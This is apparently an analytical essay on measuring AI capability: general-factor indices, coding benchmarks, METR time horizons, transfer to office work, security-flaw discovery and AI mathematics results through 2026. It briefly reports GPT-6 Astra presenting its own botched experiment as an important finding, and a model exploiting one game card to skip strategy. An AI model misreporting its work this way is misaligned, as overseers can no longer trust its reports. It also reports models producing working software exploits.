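This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took an easy benchmark, a new model took a hard one, and a middling model took both. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on one scale. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had expanded it to 41 benchmarks by June 2026, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet now scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

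The index can't show that models have a single underlying ability, because the method assumes it. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and say it is "of course not the case." It still works well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the expected scores explained an average of 81% of the variation in the real ones.

The cases where the index failed suggest that companies specialise. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so AlphaFold 2 would not have received one.

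### What a single number leaves out

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham looked for a second dimension in the data behind the index. The first dimension accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. Models scored high on the second if they were good at tasks like operating a computer or running a simulated factory, but bad at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this second dimension were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

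The second dimension was only just larger than random numbers would produce, so on statistical grounds alone it might be noise. But it matches what Anthropic, which makes Claude, was known to be working on at the time, and Ho and colleagues saw a similar split between coding and images.

Zhu used a different test and found that summarising a model with one number loses a little information. He took 96 versions of leading models from a public leaderboard in July 2026, counting each reasoning setting as a separate version. He hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors per model instead raised this to 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the prediction methods that worked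 best, but two other methods favoured the simple average.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 openly available models. A statistical model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the answers well. Larger models did better overall, but gains from size on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another. Many of the models were modified versions of a few originals, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

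### Release dates

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly across AI models than across people. One reason is that developers design each model to improve on the last, so models have gone from bad to good at nearly everything over time (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

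Zhu found that a model's release date explained half of the variation in its score on the main factor. He then subtracted the part of every benchmark score that the release date predicted, and repeated the analysis. By his measure, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the sample was small, and the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), adjusted for model size instead, which Zhu reports reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

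A substantial general factor therefore remains among models of the same age or size. That doesn't establish a single underlying ability, because companies also differ in money, data and expertise, and a rich company can improve its model at coding, law and medicine all at once. The part of the factor that the adjustment removes also reflects real differences in ability, since newer models are better.

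### Whether the general factor is fading

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew as companies followed the same recipe of larger models and more text, then shrank as they began to specialise. His evidence is a comparison of four periods, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
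| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% would be important if it were reliable, but it rests on only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test it statistically. When he randomly shuffled the scores of the seven mid-2024 models, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often.

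The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, has slightly more support, because it also appears when Krakauer adds a fifth benchmark, in graduate-level science. He takes this as a sign that models had really diverged, since each period was too short for release dates to matter much. But the average score on the five benchmarks had risen from 59% to 80%, and as models get close to full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance matters more. That would weaken the correlations even without any specialisation. When he pooled all the models and ordered them by release date, the first component on the original four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout. There is also no sign of a collapse in Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, from newer and harder benchmarks in July 2026.

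Arithmetic alone would produce the negative correlations that Krakauer offers as another reason to think that models specialise. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that getting better at one thing comes at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations average −1/4 if the leftover scores are equally spread out on each benchmark, which is almost exactly what he found. The pairs that stayed positive, which included hard mathematics with graduate science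 and school word problems with coding, are more informative.

### One ability or many purchases

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would both produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes its own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund all the improvements at once.

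A small example shows why we can't use the scores to tell the two worlds apart. Suppose a developer releases four models, each made with one more unit of effort than the last. In the deep world, each unit raises a general ability that adds 15 points in coding and 10 in law. In the contingent world, each unit consists of one coding course, which adds 15 points in coding, and one law course, which adds 10 in law. The developer then makes a fifth model by adding only a coding course.

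| Model | Coding, in either world | Law, deep world | Law, contingent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 (coding course only) | 85 | 80 | 70 |

For the first four models, the correlation between coding and law is 1 in both worlds, and no analysis of the scores could reveal which world they came from. Only the fifth model, where the developer changed one thing and not the other, tells them apart. (In the deep world, a coding course is just another way to raise general ability.)

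Burnham cites AlphaGo as an example of the contingent world. His example of the deep world is the early language models that beat specialised programs after training on ordinary web text. He considers the Claude dimension weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries. But developers might spend this money even if the training also improved their models in other fields.

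Krakauer mentions a theory from psychology that falls in between. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose a model has 100 independent small skills of equal importance, and each benchmark uses 79 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks will share about 62 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 62 ÷ 79, or 0.79. This matches Zhu's figure, even though no single ability underlies the scores.

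Overlapping skills would also explain why language models reuse the same circuits for sums and dates but not for grammar, and why controlled training on mathematics tends to help coding more than law. If skills overlap in this way, training on one subject helps another to the extent that they share skills. We can't tell from the size of the general factor alone whether it reflects how much the skills behind existing benchmarks overlap or how evenly developers spend money on them.

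### Reading a narrow jump

If the deep explanation is right, a large gain on one benchmark is strong evidence of wider ability, provided the developer didn't get it by training on the test questions. Developers would also find it hard to confine a gain to one benchmark, because the model's other scores should rise at the same time. If they don't, that is evidence against the deep explanation. Skills that nobody set out to teach, including dangerous ones such as planning a cyberattack, would improve too.

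If the contingent explanation is right, a jump mostly reflects what the developer chose to work on, and its likelihood ratio as a sign of general ability is close to 1. Dangerous skills would lag behind unless someone trained the model on them or on something similar. Models could still become very broad, since Burnham sees no obvious limit to how many subjects a company can train on. But each improvement would cost money, so progress would depend on continued investment. Forecasters should then pay more attention to what companies are buying than to their best scores.

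Whichever explanation is right, the correlations show how well one score predicts another. Epoch AI's figure for benchmarks in different categories is 0.68, which means that models' ranks on one benchmark account for about 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation in their ranks on the other. That relationship describes typical models, so it may not hold for one that has just made a narrow jump. If the developer concentrated on that one task, the usual relationship will overestimate the model's other abilities.

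Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a method that rates tasks on 18 dimensions, such as how much reasoning they need and how unusual they are. It then profiles each model on the same dimensions instead of relying on one number. When a model improves sharply on a narrow task, its profile could show which demands it has learned to meet, and therefore which other tasks it might be able to do.

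### Testing a skill that nobody trained

Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained them to do, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent one. He says outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what is in its training data. He adds that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is.

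Several recent results come close to such a test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret and thinks developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models also wrote large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results show that models' skills extend beyond the exact tasks they trained on, though a rare language still shares most of its logic with common ones. Epoch still lists the reason for the correlations as an open question. It suggests the index may mainly track how long a model can keep reasoning coherently, which would help with almost any difficult task.

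Epoch also tests models on Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. Models play it repeatedly and can take notes between games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that early models played well below expert level and hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average beaten the median human player. Astra's first results relied partly on one card that let it skip much of the game's strategy, so Epoch banned the card and published a score from games played without it. Strong play at such an obscure game fits the deep explanation better than the contingent one. But Astra was also unusually good at ARC-AGI-3's games, and training on other games could explain both results.

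The results from Haznitrama and colleagues are harder to interpret. They adapted three psychological tests used on people: finding the missing piece in a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating mistakes, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But when the pattern puzzles appeared as images, scores on them had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ordinary benchmarks.

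Visual reasoning may be a separate ability, or the models may have had trouble seeing the pictures. They did better with text than with images on all three tests, whereas people found the text version of the pattern puzzles harder. Ten models are also too few to settle the question, because the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, which includes Epoch AI's typical figure for benchmarks in different categories. It would take about 18 models for a measured correlation of 0.68 to rule out a true value as low as 0.3.

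Companies could run a cleaner test because they know what their training data contains. A company could choose a subject with checkable answers, leave it out of reinforcement learning for several successive models, and publish the scores. If those scores rose about as fast as scores in the subjects it did train on, that would be evidence that scores rise together for some reason beyond separate spending on each subject.

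## Coding benchmarks and the spread to other computer work

Every leading AI company treats coding as a priority, so it would be hard to leave out of a model's training. Unlike skill at chess or protein folding, coding ability might also spread to a great deal of other work, because a program can sort invoices, run a laboratory instrument or train another AI system. That would be system transfer. Judging whether it has happened requires knowing what coding scores measure, which has changed a lot since 2021.

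### Writing short functions

OpenAI introduced the HumanEval benchmark along with Codex, a GPT model it had trained further on code. Earlier tests usually compared a model's program with a reference solution, but a problem can have many correct solutions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed running the program instead. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the format, each of 164 hand-written problems gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test.

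The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Writing only k answers would give a noisy estimate, so researchers collect more and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (groups of k answers with none correct ÷ all possible groups of k answers)

and then average over the problems. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a problem and three are correct. Its pass@1 is 30%. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain no correct answer, so its pass@2 is 53%. More attempts can make a weak model look strong. On one HumanEval problem, a version of Codex had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, which would give it a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

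*Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) reports that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 almost none. Codex's skill therefore came largely from its training on code, whereas GPT-3's arithmetic was a by-product of its training. Two years after Codex, *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% for a system built on GPT-4.

HumanEval is no longer very informative about the best models. It had only a handful of tests per problem, so some wrong answers passed. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that adding many more tests lowered scores by up to 19.3% with one attempt per problem and up to 28.9% with 100. The problems have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen solutions during pretraining.

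### Fixing real software

SWE-bench replaced invented exercises with 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code, and must edit the code to pass the project's tests. *SWE-bench* (2023) reported that the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

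In the year that a system passed 90% on HumanEval, the best score on SWE-bench was 2%, so a jump on one coding benchmark had not predicted competence at other kinds of coding. Repairing a large program, as SWE-bench requires, involves finding the relevant files and understanding how they affect one another, which is unnecessary when writing a short function for HumanEval.

Some of the original problems were unfair. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) cites vague descriptions, tests that accepted only overly specific solutions, and software that was hard to set up. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore selected 500 better problems, known as SWE-bench Verified. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on them.

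OpenAI had stopped reporting its own SWE-bench Verified scores two months earlier. It found that leading models could reproduce some of the original programmers' fixes from memory, and that many of the problems models still failed had faulty tests. The benchmark is therefore saturated (the best scores are near the maximum) and contaminated (some models have trained on the answers).

Private code avoids the second problem. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts at tasks from companies' unpublished software, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. But the benchmark had only ten tasks, so the result may reflect those ten more than business software in general. The tasks may also be harder than SWE-bench's.

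### Measuring tasks in human working time

A percentage doesn't show how much work a model can take on. The research organisation METR therefore measures its time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The method has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
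2. An AI agent attempts every task several times, and software marks the results.
3. Researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's horizon.

With the average slope that METR found in its early data, the curve is roughly

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^0.87)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed 65% of the time at one-hour tasks and 35% of the time at four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 24 minutes.

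An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length evidently makes many tasks hard for it.

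Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

### How precise the horizons are

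The trend in time horizons is clearer than any single estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of 2025's progress fell between one and four hours, a range that contained just 14 tasks. A company that trained on similar tasks could have raised its models' measured horizon considerably without improving them much at other software work.

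The estimates also changed when METR (2026) added tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) warned that such statistical choices matter more as models complete most of the tasks.

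Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early progress may have looked faster than it was, but this can't explain the recent growth from hours to a week.

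### Why code might come first

There are three plausible reasons for coding to improve before other computer work.

- *Reach*: a program can act on anything a computer controls. A model asked to rename 5,000 files or compare two budgets can write a program to do it.
- *Checking*: a computer can run a program and see whether it passes tests, which makes coding well suited to reinforcement learning.
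- *Investment*: companies spend heavily on coding because programmers pay for good tools and because the companies employ many programmers themselves.

Of the three explanations, only reach is a form of transfer. Suppose models get better at coding this year and at accounting next year. If reach is the reason, a model trained only to code better should immediately do some accounting tasks better too. If checking is the reason, accounting improves only once someone finds a way to mark it automatically. If investment is the reason, it improves only once a company pays for the training. In the last two cases, accounting would have improved just as much without the progress in coding.

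Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where computers can check answers. The rapid progress in mathematics suggests that investment and checkable answers are enough for fast improvement, even in a skill that does not let a model control a computer. Epoch found no such acceleration on another measure, in which models had no external tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not concentrated on models working without tools, but it also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

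A model can also lead overall without leading in software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that in software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. The later GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

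If coding ability largely determined ability at other work, the best coding model should usually lead at other work too. But both companies' models are excellent at programming by the standards of a few years ago. Past a certain level, further gains in coding may add little to a model's legal work, even if being able to code at all helps a great deal.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same measure to nine existing benchmarks. It estimated how long the tasks take humans where nobody had recorded the times, so the figures are rough.

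| Work | Horizon, mostly early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving a Tesla | Measured differently | About 20 months |

In the first row, coding, science and mathematics had similar horizons and improved at about the same rate. That doesn't suggest that progress in coding caused the improvement in the other two.

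Operating a computer through its screen is a better test of how far coding ability spreads, because a coding model already controls the same machine through programs. Yet time horizons on screen-based tasks were about 50 times shorter than on coding tasks. If horizons double every four months, closing a fiftyfold gap takes almost two years. One reason for the gap may be clumsy tools. On one benchmark of screen-based tasks, 75% of the failures examined were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model can know which menu it needs and still miss it. It may do better to write a program instead, but not all software allows that.

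Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, so video length was a poor guide to difficulty. Price was also a poor guide to the difficulty of freelance programming jobs, since OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slowing, but it had looked mostly at fields where AI was already good. Its sample included little of the work of managers and nurses, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR also expected benchmarks to be easier than real work, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on.

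### From coding agents to office agents

Companies have turned coding agents into general office agents with few changes. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 as a tool for programmers, but customers also used it to research holidays, make presentations and tidy their email. In January 2026 the company released Claude Cowork, which offers much the same agent to people who don't program. The agent reads files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again, and these steps are useful in almost any work with documents.

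This is the best evidence that coding advances extend to other computer work, because the same trained model did that work through much the same software. The model could already write and summarise, and the coding tools let it apply those skills to someone's files. The evidence doesn't show that coding practice improved the model's judgement about what a good presentation contains.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested how far progress in coding extends to other computer work. They gave six leading models five categories of work that staff at their organisation, Epoch AI, regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics. They marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

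All of those tasks would still have needed revision. Fable could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when Fable had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its program ran, but a competent researcher would have noticed that the result was meaningless.

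The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a later test met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Paid work in other occupations

Two larger benchmarks of paid work give very different impressions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals compare an AI's document, spreadsheet or design with one by an experienced person, without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

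The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and video production. A project counts as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects.

The difference between 47.6% and 2.5% has more to do with the tasks than with the agents. GDPval's tasks come with a clear request and the necessary files, and the result is usually a file that an office program can open. Freelance projects are longer, and many depend on seeing or hearing whether the result is good. An agent can often produce a 3D model by writing code, but it also has to notice if a chair leg doesn't touch the floor. Kan and colleagues object that GDPval covers occupations chosen for their share of the economy rather than for how much powerful AI could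 contribute to them, so even an agent with a high score might not have been tested on the most consequential work.

METR has also begun to test judgement. In its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also marked philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This was some progress, but coding horizons had grown several times over in the same year.

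### When scores rise and work does not speed up

Early trials of coding assistants were encouraging. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server. Those with an AI assistant finished 55.8% faster. The task was new to everyone, self-contained and easy to check, like a benchmark problem.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on real projects when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen programmers chose 246 tasks from software they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

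METR, which ran this trial, was also finding during this period that AI could complete about half of hour-long software tasks. The results are compatible because METR's time horizons compare AI with people who are new to a task, while the programmers in this trial knew their software extremely well. The programmers also had to read, correct and often discard what the AI wrote, whereas a benchmark only measures whether the code passes the tests.

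The slowdown was probably temporary. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real gain might be larger, because some programmers kept out of the trial tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. So benchmark gains did carry over to real work, but later and less than the scores suggested.

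Newer figures from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), summarised by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Of these tasks, they completed 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs OpenAI's models. This success rate suggests a horizon of perhaps three hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

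In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares two estimates of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Extending METR's trend to September gives 26.7 hours, while he estimates about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data, a 133-fold difference. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch's index rather than measuring it directly, and he acknowledges that employees may give agents some tasks that nobody could do. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but only a very large error would remove the gap.

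### Finding software flaws

Finding security flaws, which are mistakes in software that an attacker could exploit, is the clearest case of a dangerous skill that followed from better coding. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, some decades old. It restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first.

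Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find security flaws, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That would make it a by-product ability. The link to coding is plausible because fixing a bug and finding a security flaw both start with noticing where a program does something its author did not intend.

Outsiders can't check the account because Anthropic has not published the training data. Even if the model was "not explicitly trained" for these skills, it could have had plenty of relevant practice, since fixing security flaws is a normal part of software work and would appear in any large collection of coding tasks. The account also covers only the first Mythos model, so Anthropic may have trained later ones differently. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate how hard its models' dangerous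 skills are to foresee, except perhaps to make the models sound impressive.

Ordinary coding scores were a poor guide to how much better Mythos Preview would be at exploiting software flaws. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points above the 80.8% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. In Anthropic's test on flaws in the web browser Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

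Part of the explanation may be the same as for GPT-3's sums, where every step had to be right. If an attack needs 20 steps, increasing a model's success rate at each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the attack from about 1% to 36%. A moderate improvement in coding could therefore turn a skill that barely existed into a practical one between one model and the next.

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Some of the increase comes from more people searching for flaws with AI tools, so the count doesn't directly measure what the best model can do. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled.

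## Research mathematics in 2026 and what it says about other research

Computers can check much of the work in mathematics, as they can in coding. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. If models this good at mathematics can also do research whose results are harder to check, that would be system transfer. Several people predicted in writing what such feats would mean, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

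### What people said beforehand

In a published conversation from late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, debated how suddenly AI progresses and looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano expected gradual progress wherever many people were working on a problem, with large jumps mostly in neglected fields. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly hard to predict and was more willing to expect jumps.

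Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on betting about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. It would raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds (a likelihood ratio of 2), and his probability of a sudden, very fast takeoff in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would be little evidence about "deep facts about intelligence", or about whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems by computer. Yudkowsky saw the forecast as one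 of several ways to tell their views apart. He had also named outcomes that Christiano's view made more likely, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before AI ended the world.

A commenter who had helped run a similar competition pointed out that narrow methods could be enough to win gold. The five easiest problems of 2015 included geometry and equations of standard types, so a program with a special solver for each type might have scored 35 points out of 42. A medal won that way would have deserved a ratio closer to 1. By contrast, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* expressed doubt that anything else fundamental would remain once AI could beat people at mathematics.

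In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo noted that systems that were far from general had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with an AI designing molecular machines that proteins could help to build. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem", because only the second offers a way to change the world decisively.

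### From contest problems to open ones

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that an AI had won gold. Both companies used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, whereas a year earlier AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into Lean. The medals are therefore better evidence of general reasoning than they would be if a collection of specialized solvers had won them. Both models solved five of the six problems and missed the sixth, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule.

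Progress was similar on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Models solved under 2% of the problems when Epoch AI introduced it in late 2024. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) reports that they reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of that year.

Unlike FrontierMath's questions, problems in research mathematics don't come with known answers. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions right. By then an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. As of August, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported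 significant progress on a related problem.

On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result that requires no outside force, produced with a great deal of help from AI.

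A computer-checked proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written argument is right. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof of the September result doesn't match its written proof. The theorem stands, but mathematicians who want to know why it is true can't assume that Lean has checked the written explanation.

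### Hundreds of results in one day

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most of the others were general proofs.

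OpenAI said its model took three hours per result on average. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,700 to $17,000 per fully solved problem. The method behind most of these results was therefore much cheaper than the thousands of agents OpenAI had used on Navier–Stokes.

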